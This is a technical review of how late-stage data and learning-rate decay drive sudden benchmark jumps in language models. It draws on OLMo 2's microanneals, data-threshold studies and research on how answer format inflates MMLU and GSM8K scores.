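The report on *MiniLingua* (2025), a small model for European languages, attributes a sharp late drop in loss to better data, but the learning rate also fell to zero over the same final 10% of training. Walsh and colleagues separated the effect of the data from that of the learning rate. They started several runs from the same 7B checkpoint and trained each on 50 billion tokens with the same falling learning rate. One run continued on the original pretraining mix, while the others used filtered web pages with various additions. GSM\* is the team's sample of 200 GSM8K test questions.

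| Data while the rate fell to zero | Multiple-choice suite | MMLU | Generative tasks | GSM\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 69.6 | 59.8 | 63.2 | 28.5 |
| Original pretraining mix | 74.0 | 61.8 | 64.5 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web, code, reference texts | 75.2 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 28.5 |
| Filtered web, reference texts, instructions | 74.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 46.0 |
| Filtered web, reference texts, mathematics | 75.7 | 62.3 | 69.7 | 52.0 |
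| Filtered web, reference texts, mathematics, instructions | 75.7 | 63.1 | 70.2 | 46.5 |

On the multiple-choice suite, the control gained 4.4 of the 6.1 points that the fullest mix gained, or 72%. On MMLU, it gained 2.0 of 3.3 points, or 61%. (The text of the OLMo 2 report misprints the 2.0 as 20.) On the generative tasks, in which the model writes out its answer, the control gained 1.3 of 7.0 points, or 19%. On GSM\*, it lost 1.5 points while the fullest mix gained 18.

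GSM\* has only 200 questions, so its scores are imprecise. For a model that answers 28% of them correctly, the standard error is √(0.28 × 0.72 / 200), or about 3 points. The control's loss of 1.5 points is a difference of three questions, so annealing could really have helped or hurt by several points. It is very unlikely to have produced the 18-point gain, which is 36 questions. The trial mixes also used only a preliminary selection of mathematics. The finished model gained 43 points on the full GSM8K, and annealing could explain an even smaller share of that gain.

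Cleaner web text improved GSM\* no more than the lower learning rate had. The model trained on a mix of filtered web pages, code and reference texts scored the same as the starting checkpoint, even though the mix also contained almost 3% mathematical web pages and a small amount of GSM8K's training split. The score changed only when the team added instructions or a much larger share of mathematics. The LLM-jp experiments also support this, since their 7.7B model gained more on GSM8K at a fixed learning rate than at a falling one.

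The control doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate, because it also gave the model another 50 billion tokens of training. The team didn't run the same tokens at an unchanged rate, so the 4.4-point gain on the multiple-choice suite is an upper estimate of the lower rate's effect, though more of the same text would probably have added little. The gain also comes from a single run.

It isn't clear why annealing helps so much more with multiple choice than with word problems. One plausible reason is that a model gets a multiple-choice question right if it gives the correct option even a slightly higher probability than the others, so removing a little noise can correct many close cases. A word problem requires a whole series of correct steps, and removing noise helps little if the model can't work out the next step.

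### A second decomposition: Trillion 7B

The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) makes a similar comparison for a run that was still at its full learning rate. Trillion Labs took a checkpoint of Trillion 7B, a multilingual model built around Korean, after 1.8 trillion tokens and trained four versions of it on 20 billion more. One version stayed at the full learning rate, and the other three were annealed. Of those three, one used the original data, one used more strictly filtered text, and one used the filtered text with larger shares of mathematics, code and languages other than English. The scores are from Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU.

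| Version | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rate | 53.00 | 44.00 | 42.25 | 42.75 | 45.5 |
| Lower rate, original data | 56.75 | 44.50 | 43.50 | 48.75 | 48.4 |
| Lower rate, better text | 61.00 | 45.50 | 46.75 | 49.77 | 50.8 |
| Lower rate, better text, new proportions | 63.25 | 48.75 | 50.00 | 50.50 | 53.1 |

On average, lowering the learning rate added 2.9 points, better text added 2.4, and the new data proportions added another 2.4. Lowering the rate alone therefore accounts for 38% of the gain, compared with 61% on MMLU in OLMo 2. The higher starting rate here should have made that share larger, but the curated data also contributed more, about 4.7 points compared with 1.3 in OLMo 2.

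The results for individual languages are too noisy to interpret. Annealing alone added 6 points in Chinese and half a point in Korean, with no obvious reason for the difference. Nearly all the scores are multiples of a quarter of a point, which suggests a test of about 400 questions per language and a standard error of about 2.5 points. The developers didn't report mathematics scores for these versions, so OLMo 2's control remains the main evidence on the benchmark with the largest jump.

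### When the best data arrives too late

The lower learning rate and the better data each affect how well the other works, so their contributions don't simply add up, as these decompositions assume. The Index developers trained models with a cosine schedule and with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of the run. Warmup-stable-decay with curated data scored highest, at 38.10. With the cosine schedule, the curated data slightly lowered the score. The developers suspect that the model needed time to adapt to the new text, and that the learning rate was by then too low to allow it.

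This is plausible because the learning rate scales every update, so lowering it shrinks the useful part along with the noise. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the last tenth of the decay contains 10% of its tokens but only 1% of the learning rate summed over all its steps, so even high-quality text placed there can hardly change the model.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of web text, comparing text sorted from worst to best by a quality score with the same text in random order. At a constant learning rate, the sorted text gave a clearly lower loss on held-out high-quality text. When they lowered the rate to near zero, this advantage largely disappeared, and the sorted version averaged 50.3 on benchmarks against 50.6 for the random order.

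Two remedies helped. One was to stop the decay at about a third of the peak rate. The other was to keep the rate constant and average the last six checkpoints, which removes noise without shrinking the steps. This raised the sorted version to 51.0. In a separate test with a mid-training phase, the usual schedule with random order scored 47.5, averaging alone scored 47.7, and sorting and averaging together scored 48.7. Sorting only the data in the final phase brought no gain. These differences are small, and "wastes" in the paper's title is a strong word for a loss of about one point. The models also scored only about 30 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25.

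The best place for good data depends on how much of it the finished model retains. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, devised a way to measure this. They take a finished model, go back through its training batches in order, and compute its loss on each one:

R(t) = L(Bₜ; θ_T),

where Bₜ is the batch from step t and θ_T are the final weights. If the model had retained everything equally well, this training re-evaluation curve would be flat. In fact it has a low point, which marks the batches that left the strongest trace.

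To test whether the low point of the re-evaluation curve is also the best place for special data, the team trained ten models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. Each model saw the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of the run, and the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the steps. The low point came before that drop, and the model that saw the code-rich text there had the lowest loss on code. A developer going by the ordinary training loss, which fell quickly after the drop, might have placed the text too late. The low point also predicted the best tenth when the learning rate fell gradually. With a steady decline to zero, it comes slightly before the end, so the usual practice of putting the best data last is nearly right in that case.

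Two opposing effects shape the curve. AdamW, the usual optimiser, makes the final weights a weighted average of all the updates, in which updates at a higher learning rate count for more, but later updates gradually overwrite earlier ones. Data therefore has less effect on the final model if it comes too early and is overwritten, or too late, when the learning rate is low. Bergsma and colleagues can predict the curve from the schedule before training begins, and they find that the last 5.7% of the OLMo 2 13B run, when it trained on its curated data, coincides with the predicted low point.

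They also offer a new explanation for why Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 gained nothing from the GSM8K training split. Meta lowered that model's learning rate to zero over the final 40 million tokens, from a value that was already tiny. With 16 million tokens in each batch, that is about three steps, too few for the model to learn anything. If Meta used this schedule for its test, that alone could explain the result.

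*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), the most thorough study of timing so far, reports more than 250 runs. In the main runs, a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, the model reached a lower loss on mathematics if the mathematics came early, mixed with web text. When the rate stayed constant, saving the mathematics for the very end worked better. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the model began seeing mathematics and lowering it only near the end. This was true in all 19 comparisons, and the best decay covered the last 10–40% of the period in which the model saw mathematics.

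In OLMo 2, by contrast, the learning rate began to fall as soon as the curated data arrived, starting from less than a fifth of its peak. One result from Walsh and colleagues hints that this made the jump smaller. When they compared peak rates after 2 trillion tokens, the model with the higher rate finished 2.8 points ahead on GSM8K, though chance could explain the gap. If the newer findings carry over from loss to benchmark scores, and from small models to large ones, the same curated data could have produced a larger jump with a later decay.

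## How can so few tokens change the scores so much?

Although the late stage is a small part of the training run, it is large compared with the amount of mathematics the model saw earlier. This explains only part of the jump, because Walsh and colleagues produced most of the gain on grade-school word problems with less than 1% as much mathematics as OLMo 2 had already seen.

### A small part of the run, a large part of the mathematics

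OLMo 2's pretraining mix had two mathematics sources. OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, had 12.2 billion tokens, and Algebraic Stack, a collection of mathematical code and proofs, had 11.8 billion. Together they made up 0.6% of the pretraining mix, while mathematics made up 20.8% of the 50-billion-token late mix.

| Kind of text | Pretraining mix | Late mix | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
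| Mathematics | 24.0 billion tokens (0.6%) | 10.7 billion (20.8%) | × 34 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion (0.09%) | 3.7 billion (7.1%) | × 75 |
| Academic papers | 58.6 billion (1.5%) | 3.0 billion (5.9%) | × 4 |
| Web pages | 3,710 billion (95.2%) | 24 billion (47.2%) | × 0.5 |
| Instructions | No separate source | 8.5 billion (16.6%) | – |

The late mix is 1.3% of the size of the pretraining mix, but it has 45% as much mathematics. With the pretraining mix's share of mathematics, the model would have needed another 1.7 trillion tokens to get that much. The comparison is rough, because ordinary web pages also contain some mathematics. If 1% of the web text was mathematical, the model had already trained on about 61 billion tokens of mathematics, and the late mix added 18% to that, which is still much more than 1.3%.

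Giving a source a larger share of the training data doesn't guarantee a large jump in scores. The share of Wikipedia and Wikibooks rose more than that of mathematics, yet the 7B model gained only 7.9 points on Natural Questions, which tests recall of facts found in Wikipedia. The model had already seen the same articles during pretraining. Most of the late mathematics was new to it, and much of that was generated problems with worked solutions, which are rare on the web.

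### Most of the gain from 200 million tokens

Microanneals, the short annealing runs that developers use to judge a dataset, show how little mathematics data is enough to change the scores. The OLMo 2 team started them from the pretrained 7B model and generally used roughly equal amounts of mathematics and web text. The learning rate fell linearly to zero in every run, however short. The 19 microanneals used 130 billion tokens in total, fewer than the combined total for the three runs behind the final 7B model.

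The first two experiments used the same roughly 200 million tokens of mathematics, in different proportions and with different numbers of copies. GSM\* is again the sample of 200 GSM8K test questions.

| Training data | Total tokens | Share of mathematics | GSM\* | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | – | – | 28.5 | 59.8 |
| One copy | 576 million | 35% | 63.5 | 60.1 |
| One copy, more web text | 1.72 billion | 12% | 61.0 | 60.9 |
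| Two copies | 798 million | 51% | 66.0 | 60.3 |
| Four copies | 1.57 billion | 51% | 65.0 | 60.5 |

The smallest run raised GSM\* by 35 points using about 0.014% as many tokens as pretraining. When the team later ran the full late stage on six mixes of 50 billion tokens each, the best run on each mix scored between 59.5 and 73.5 on the same questions. The smallest run had already reached that range with about a hundredth as many tokens.

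The first experiment changed the share of mathematics but not the amount, since the more diluted mixture just added web text. Its result supports the team's conclusion that mathematics doesn't need to dominate the mix, at least for shares between 12% and 35%. The second experiment increased the amount, but only by repeating the same problems. The team concluded that some duplication helps, which is less certain. On 200 questions, a score near 63% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and the difference between one copy and two is five questions. (The report's text gives 61 for the single copy, where its table has 63.5.)

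Repetition at this level is unlikely to do much harm. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, trained models on web text mixed with up to seven copies of a smaller dataset. The loss on held-out mathematics was lowest at around five copies, while the loss on code, Wikipedia and medical text was lowest with fewer. They spread the copies over a whole pretraining run, so the best number for a short anneal may be different.

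More varied data didn't add much either. In a third experiment, the model scored 65.5 after training on about 3 billion tokens of rewritten word problems from another source, only 2 points more than it scored with a fifteenth as much mathematics. If the model had been learning to solve word problems from scratch, its score should have kept rising as it saw more of them. The early plateau suggests that pretraining had already taught it most of what it needed.

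Reliable arithmetic may have been one such part. The 200 million tokens came partly from a dataset that includes 11 million tokens of simple calculations like 77 × 14 = 1078. According to Walsh and colleagues, these greatly reduced the model's mistakes within individual steps. If a problem takes k steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability qᵏ. For four steps, raising q from 0.73 to 0.89 raises the success rate from 28% to 63%, which is almost exactly the jump on GSM\*. Real problems vary in length and their errors are not independent, but the calculation illustrates how a much smaller improvement in per-step accuracy can more than double the score.

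The data was also very close to the test. It included GSM8K's own training problems, copies with all the numbers changed, and versions that a language model had rewritten. Most of the 24 billion mathematics tokens from pretraining were nothing like a grade-school word problem with a worked solution, so the 200 million tokens may have greatly increased the amount of relevant data the model had seen.

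### Slower gains from broader data

An earlier study used data less closely matched to the tests, and the mathematics score rose more slowly. In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model at the software company Databricks on 1 trillion tokens. Near the end of training, they removed the least filtered web text, which had been 34% of the mix, and raised specialised sources from 7% to 35% and code from 22% to 35%. They called this domain upsampling. Every version was trained on the same total number of tokens, so the gains don't come from longer training.

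| Final part of the run on the new mix | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval (programming) | Average of a 35-task suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.69 | 14.71 | 17.23 | 35.37 |
| 5% (50 billion tokens) | 40.20 | 16.98 | 18.50 | 37.63 |
| 10% (100 billion) | 43.19 | 20.47 | 20.39 | 38.46 |
| 20% (200 billion) | 42.59 | 22.97 | 23.40 | 39.32 |
| 30% (300 billion) | 41.78 | 24.56 | 24.17 | 38.89 |

The MMLU score rose quickly and then slipped. Scores on GSM8K and HumanEval were still improving after 300 billion tokens, and the first 50 billion produced less than a quarter of GSM8K's total gain. The OLMo 2 microanneal gained three and a half times as many points on its GSM8K sample with about 0.2% as many tokens. The two models aren't directly comparable, since OLMo 2 had trained on four times as much text and started with a higher score. But the contrast suggests that a jump from very few tokens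 requires data that closely resembles the test. Broader mathematical text also helps, over tens or hundreds of billions of tokens.

The overall average fell when the new mix was used for more than the last 20% of training, so Blakeney and colleagues recommended it for only the last 10–20%. They didn't rule out that another mix, used throughout training, could do as well, but finding one would have taken many full training runs.

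### Why mathematics might affect multiple choice

In the same study, Blakeney and colleagues repeated the 10% version without its mathematical datasets to measure how much those datasets contributed. The GSM8K score fell from 20.47 to 11.37, as one would expect. More surprisingly, MMLU also fell, from 43.19 to 29.71, which is lower than the 35.69 the model reached with no upsampling.

Missing subject knowledge can't plausibly explain the 13.5-point drop in the overall MMLU score. About a third of MMLU's 57 subjects are in mathematics, science and technology, so the model's average on them would have to fall by about 40 points to cause the whole drop. Guessing gives 25%, so that average would have to start at 65% or more, in a model that scored 43% overall. Scores also fell on tests that need little mathematics, from 43.35 to 26.48 in reading comprehension and from 42.33 to 31.76 in commonsense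 reasoning. Language understanding and programming scores hardly changed.

One explanation is that the mathematical datasets helped the model answer multiple-choice questions of any kind. To score on MMLU, a model must connect the right answer with its letter, and this model had only recently begun to do so. A version trained on the same original mix for half as long scored 24.70, no better than guessing. If the mathematical data contained many questions with lettered options, removing it for 100 billion tokens could have weakened this new skill. Blakeney and colleagues didn't test this, but they could have by scoring the models in cloze format, which ranks the text of each possible answer and leaves out the letters.

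OLMo 2 fits this explanation. It scored 59.8 on MMLU before its late stage, so it could already handle the format, and adding mathematics to its trial mixes didn't raise MMLU further. The Databricks result may also be partly chance, since each version was a single run and scores may fluctuate widely when a model is just learning how to answer such questions. Either way, the drop isn't evidence that mathematics teaches general knowledge.

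### Late data as a bridge

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) argue more generally, in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, that late data helps when it serves as a bridge between web text and the task a developer later fine-tunes the model for. Fine-tuning on very different text can change the weights in ways that make the model worse at its earlier text. Training on late data first can bring the weights closer to what the new task requires, so fine-tuning has to change them less.

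They express this as an upper limit on forgetting. Let J_P be the loss on pretraining text and J_T the loss on the new task, and let fine-tuning take K steps at learning rate η from weights θ₀. For a small enough η, the increase in J_P is at most

−η Σ ⟨∇J_P(θₖ), ∇J_T(θₖ)⟩ + L_P η (J_T(θ₀) − J_T\*),

where the sum runs over the K steps, J_T\* is the lowest possible loss on the task, and L_P limits how sharply J_P can curve. The first term is positive when the changes that would improve the task mostly conflict with those that would improve predictions of ordinary text. The second is smaller when the model is already good at the task before fine-tuning, and this is where mid-training helps. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, a lower value doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

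To predict which data makes a good bridge, Liu and colleagues compare how often each token occurs in two datasets, ignoring word order. The proximity advantage of a late mix M for a task T is

PA(M → T) = prox(M, T) − prox(C4, T),

where prox measures the similarity and C4 is the web text used for pretraining. They trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, introduced one of five kinds of data partway through, and fine-tuned each model on four tasks. In the smallest models, the proximity advantage correlated strongly with the improvement (r = 0.87), and the correlation was weaker in larger ones.

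The gains came from a few cases where the late data closely matched the task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, late code reduced the loss on Python code after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888, and late mathematics reduced the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. None of the other 18 combinations of data and task changed the loss by more than 0.02. OLMo 2's gains were similarly uneven.

The results for instruction data are harder to reconcile with OLMo 2's. In OLMo 2's trials, adding instructions without mathematics raised GSM\* from 28.5 to 46.0. Liu and colleagues found that Flan, the main source of those instructions, made no difference to the GSM8K loss after fine-tuning on GSM8K itself. Their models were much smaller, and Flan made up only 5% of the late mix. But fine-tuning on GSM8K teaches a model how the answers should look, so a little fine-tuning may have produced part of OLMo 2's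 gain even without the instructions.

Liu and colleagues also found that keeping web text in the mix was better than switching to specialised text alone. A 160-million-parameter model reached a Python loss of 2.134 with 20% code from an early point, and 2.219 with pure code near the end, even though the pure-code version saw about twice as many code tokens. The pure code also came later, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping web text.

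A separate experiment varied the starting point and the share of code. An 80% share gave the best result when it began early, but did much worse than a 10% share when it began after 105 billion of the 128 billion tokens. Raising the share also didn't make up for starting later. Results worsened from 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens, to 20% at 63 billion, to 30% at 84 billion, even though the last two versions were trained on more code than the first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weights lose plasticity, or become less able to adapt. A simpler possible explanation is the learning rate, which followed a cosine curve. If the curve ended near zero, the rate had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak by 105 billion tokens. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

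In slides for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Liu and colleagues advise starting mid-training earlier when the later task is further from web text. They leave open how well their account applies to larger models. Their account also concerns performance after fine-tuning, while a base model's benchmark jump occurs before any fine-tuning, so proximity can suggest which data will cause a jump but not how large it will be.

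### When a small share teaches nothing

Concentrating data in a short stage can matter even if the model sees no more of it in total. Experiments in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) provide one reason. Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed web text with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and tested how many of these facts the models could recall.

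The models learned almost none of the biographies when these made up too small a share of the training mix. A 70-million-parameter model recalled close to nothing when the share was 10–25%, and improved steadily once it passed 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, trained on four times as many biographies, stayed near zero up to 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. At a 20% share, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing even after 512 billion tokens of training, when it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

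Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing the model to someone packing a bag of limited size. The model can store only so much, and training favours whatever reduces the average loss most for the space it takes up. A rare fact reduces that average very little. Until it becomes common enough, using the same space to improve predictions of web text is worth more, however often the fact has appeared in total. Larger models have already used the most valuable patterns in web text and have space left for rarer ones. If M is the model's capacity and its web loss falls as M^(−α), the theory predicts that the minimum frequency for learning a fact is proportional to

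1 / M^(α+1).

The exponent predicted from the loss on web text was 1.28, and experiments with biographies gave 1.15. With an exponent of 1.15, a model ten times as large can learn facts about fourteen times rarer.

The theory predicts that a model can learn more from less data, and the experiments confirmed this. Gu and colleagues discarded almost half of the biographies but kept the share of biographies in the training data fixed, so the remaining ones appeared more often. The 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from near zero to about 40%. In another test, they continued training a model on real biographies from Wikipedia. Adding short summaries of the main facts, with 30% as many tokens as the original text, increased the number of facts it learned twentyfold. Developers do something similar when they turn web pages into compact questions and answers for the late mix.

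A late stage may therefore bring some facts and methods above their threshold for the first time. OLMo 2's late mathematics would have made up less than 0.3% of the text if it had been spread evenly over the run, but concentrating it at the end raised its share to about 21%. Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for calculating the slope between two points when they varied the share of slope examples in a mathematical dataset.

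The result may not apply directly to GSM8K. A model has to memorise invented biographies one by one, whereas a method of calculation works for many problems and takes up little space for how much it is used. OLMo 2 also solved about a quarter of GSM8K before its late stage, so its mathematical skills as a whole were not below a threshold. If the microanneal data did have a threshold, it must be below 12%, since reducing the share to that level barely lowered the score. Thresholds are more likely to apply to particular facts and methods, each at a different share. A benchmark that draws on many of them could then improve gradually even if the model learned each one suddenly.

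### Early or late?

Thresholds favour concentrating scarce data, and a falling learning rate favours doing so near the end. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), an observational study, gives some support to saving such data for late in training. It estimates how much individual texts contributed to learning at different points, and finds that scientific and mathematical texts contributed more later than at first. But several controlled experiments from 2026 suggest that some of the data should come early.

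Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from the target domain. Their baseline put all the target data at the end of training, while the learning rate was falling. Mixing web text into this final stage lowered the loss on the target domain. To match that loss, the baseline would have needed 1.85 times as much target data for mathematics and 2.06 times as much for instructions. When they also moved part of the target data into the first stage, these figures rose to 2.49 and 4.80. For code, moving data earlier brought no further benefit.

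The advantage of early data can be larger after more training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed amount of music data between pretraining and a separate later stage, so that every model saw all of it exactly once. They then fine-tuned the models on chemistry. Before this fine-tuning, the models that had received all the music data late predicted music best. Afterwards, the models that had received some of it during pretraining predicted music better, because they had forgotten less.

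The two findings are compatible because late concentration gives the highest performance immediately, while early exposure helps the model keep what it has learned. A benchmark jump at the end of mid-training reflects only the immediate effect, so it may overstate how well late placement works after post-training. Kotha and Liang found that early data improved even the immediate loss in two domains. Unlike Feng and colleagues, they optimised the share of web text and the division between stages together. In both studies, the best arrangement usually had some data in each stage.

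Both studies used small models to test when to introduce the data, and they measured loss instead of benchmark scores. Like their compromise, OLMo 2's recipe includes some mathematics from the start and much more at the end, but the early and late mathematics were different kinds of text. Walsh and colleagues did not train a version with the late problems and solutions spread over the whole run, so it is unknown how much of the 43-point gain on GSM8K depended on putting them last. Finding out at full scale would mean repeating 4 trillion tokens of pretraining.

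## How much of the jump is familiarity with the question format?

Familiarity with lettered answers explains most of the lead that newer base models have over older ones on MMLU. Familiarity with the format probably also explains part of the jump on GSM8K, but no experiment has cleanly separated learning how to set out a solution from learning how to find one. Most of the evidence comes from comparing different models, so it shows only indirectly what mid-training does to a single model.

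### Newer and older models at equal compute

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) introduced the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge of a benchmark's task, but not its test questions, during training. This includes adding instruction data to pretraining and choosing a data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. OLMo 2's late stage is a clear example, since the team chose some of its data to raise GSM8K scores.

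Selecting training text for its similarity to a benchmark can be hard to detect in the data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks ordinary web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. Even the highest-ranked pages are only moderately similar to any question (about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), so a search for copied questions would not reveal this kind of selection.

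To measure how much such practices affect scores, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided them at November 2023, because developers began to report instruction data in pretraining at around that time. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its parameters times its training tokens, and fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε,

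where A is the benchmark score, C the compute, r the score from guessing, and ε random error. Scores stay at the guessing level until log C reaches c, and then rise with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. It came to 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Every model was then fine-tuned on the same task data and tested again. The data for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks (30 million tokens), and the data for GSM8K was about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions (200 million tokens). After three passes over the data, the gap between older and newer models was about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and some that had scored no better than chance improved by 10 points or more.

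The result held when the team moved the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024. It also held on MMLU when they searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for newer models only, which shifted the gap from half a point in favour of older models to half a point in favour of newer ones. Models trained with more compute still scored higher after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not just make all models equal.

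Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the gap by taking older models and fine-tuning a copy of each for a single pass over the task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the team then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

In another check, they trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only compute and GSM8K score. It was 74% accurate, but did little better than chance (52.5%) when the older models had been fine-tuned. A modest amount of task data is therefore enough to produce a gap of this size. This doesn't prove that task data caused the actual gap, because most developers don't publish their pretraining data.

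### The same questions without the letters

A more direct test for multiple choice changes only the format of the question. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options and the evaluator compares the probabilities of their letters. In cloze format, the prompt leaves out the list and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the answer texts, usually with a correction for their length. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag traditionally use cloze format, while MMLU uses letters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested all three benchmarks in both formats.

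| Benchmark | Gap in cloze format | Gap in lettered format | Lettered gap after shared fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

The gaps in the lettered format are large and favour the newer models, but none of the other gaps is statistically significant. (The lettered gap on MMLU is 6.8 points in this comparison and 7.3 in the main one.) Without letters, the newer models had no clear advantage on ARC or HellaSwag, and their advantage on MMLU nearly disappeared. Memorised test questions can't easily explain this pattern, because the questions are the same in both formats. The newer models were mainly better at matching an answer to its letter.

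However, cloze format isn't a neutral measure of knowledge. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, without examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Lettered | Cloze | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 | +29.7 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 | +23.5 |
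| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 | −36.4 |

The better format depends on the task. A question such as "Which of the following is a renewable energy source?" makes little sense unless the model can see the options. HellaSwag asks for the likeliest continuation of a scene, which is close to what a model does in pretraining, and using lettered options lowers the score. The 36-point difference between formats on HellaSwag comes from the prompt alone and is nearly as large as OLMo 2 7B's jump on GSM8K. Adding examples to the prompt helped but didn't fully remove the effect of format. Even with ten examples, models often scored lower in the worse format than they did in the better format with none.

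Cloze format could have hidden a real difference in knowledge on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Lee and colleagues' models scored 38.6 points above that level with lettered choices but only 15.1 points above it in cloze format. If the same ratio held for the 56 older and newer models, a 6.8-point lead that came entirely from knowledge would shrink to about 2.7 points in cloze format. The observed cloze lead was 0.8 points. This rough calculation suggests that most of the original lead came from format, though a small difference in knowledge is still possible.

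Developers already allow for this effect when they test models early in training. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) uses cloze prompts because they are more reliable at that stage, and Walsh and colleagues use them for small models for a similar reason.

A model's MMLU score can rise suddenly when it learns to answer multiple-choice questions by letter. That could have happened during the late stage of the Databricks model's training, but not during OLMo 2's, because the 7B model could already handle the format.

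### What equal scores mean in mathematics

GSM8K has no lettered options to remove, so the case for familiarity depends on the shared fine-tuning, which can't separate format from skill. The 200 million tokens of fine-tuning data are problems with worked solutions, which show how to set out an answer but also give extensive practice in choosing and carrying out operations. An older model could catch up with a newer one by learning either the format or the skill.

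Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' adjustment overlaps with mid-training. It used about as much mathematics data as OLMo 2's smallest microanneal, which produced most of the gain on word problems, and both datasets draw on MetaMath, a collection of rewritten mathematics problems. Applying the adjustment to OLMo 2's pretrained checkpoint would amount to another round of mid-training. It would probably close much of the gap with the finished model, without showing what the model had learned.

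Equal scores show that newer models' advantage on GSM8K is easy to reproduce in older models with similar compute. This counts against the idea that the newer models had acquired an ability that takes trillions of tokens to learn. But the advantage could still be a real skill that models learn quickly, rather than familiarity with the question format.

In their formal causal argument, the team assumes that the benefit of task data eventually levels off and that the fine-tuning brought every model to that point. They cite the equal scores as some evidence for this. However, the benefit could level off in the same way if the data were teaching arithmetic and planning.

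Results on harder benchmarks are mixed. Shared fine-tuning removed the gap on GPQA, a test of expert-level science, and on MuSR, a reasoning test. It only narrowed the gap on MMLU Pro, from 3.6 points to 2.4, and on the hardest MATH problems, from 1.6 to 1.3. Both remaining gaps were statistically significant.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data did not match these tests well enough. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the training questions had four. When they randomly removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. They point out that MATH problems contain many more typeset formulas than the training data, but they didn't test whether this explains the remaining gap. That gap could also mean that newer models really are slightly better at hard mathematics.

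### Adjusting without worked solutions

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. Comparing models after fine-tuning them on a single dataset may therefore partly measure how well that dataset suits each model.

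One adjustment gives the model no worked solutions. It starts with reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, which introduces the model to the task. The model then answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times and receives a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. It never sees the correct answers to those questions. Using a different initial question changed the MATH500 score by less than 1%.

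Wang and Heckel applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, and to several versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. In published results, the further-trained versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After the adjustment, the gap almost disappeared. This is better evidence for familiarity than the GSM8K result, because the adjustment can't teach a method that the model never produces itself.

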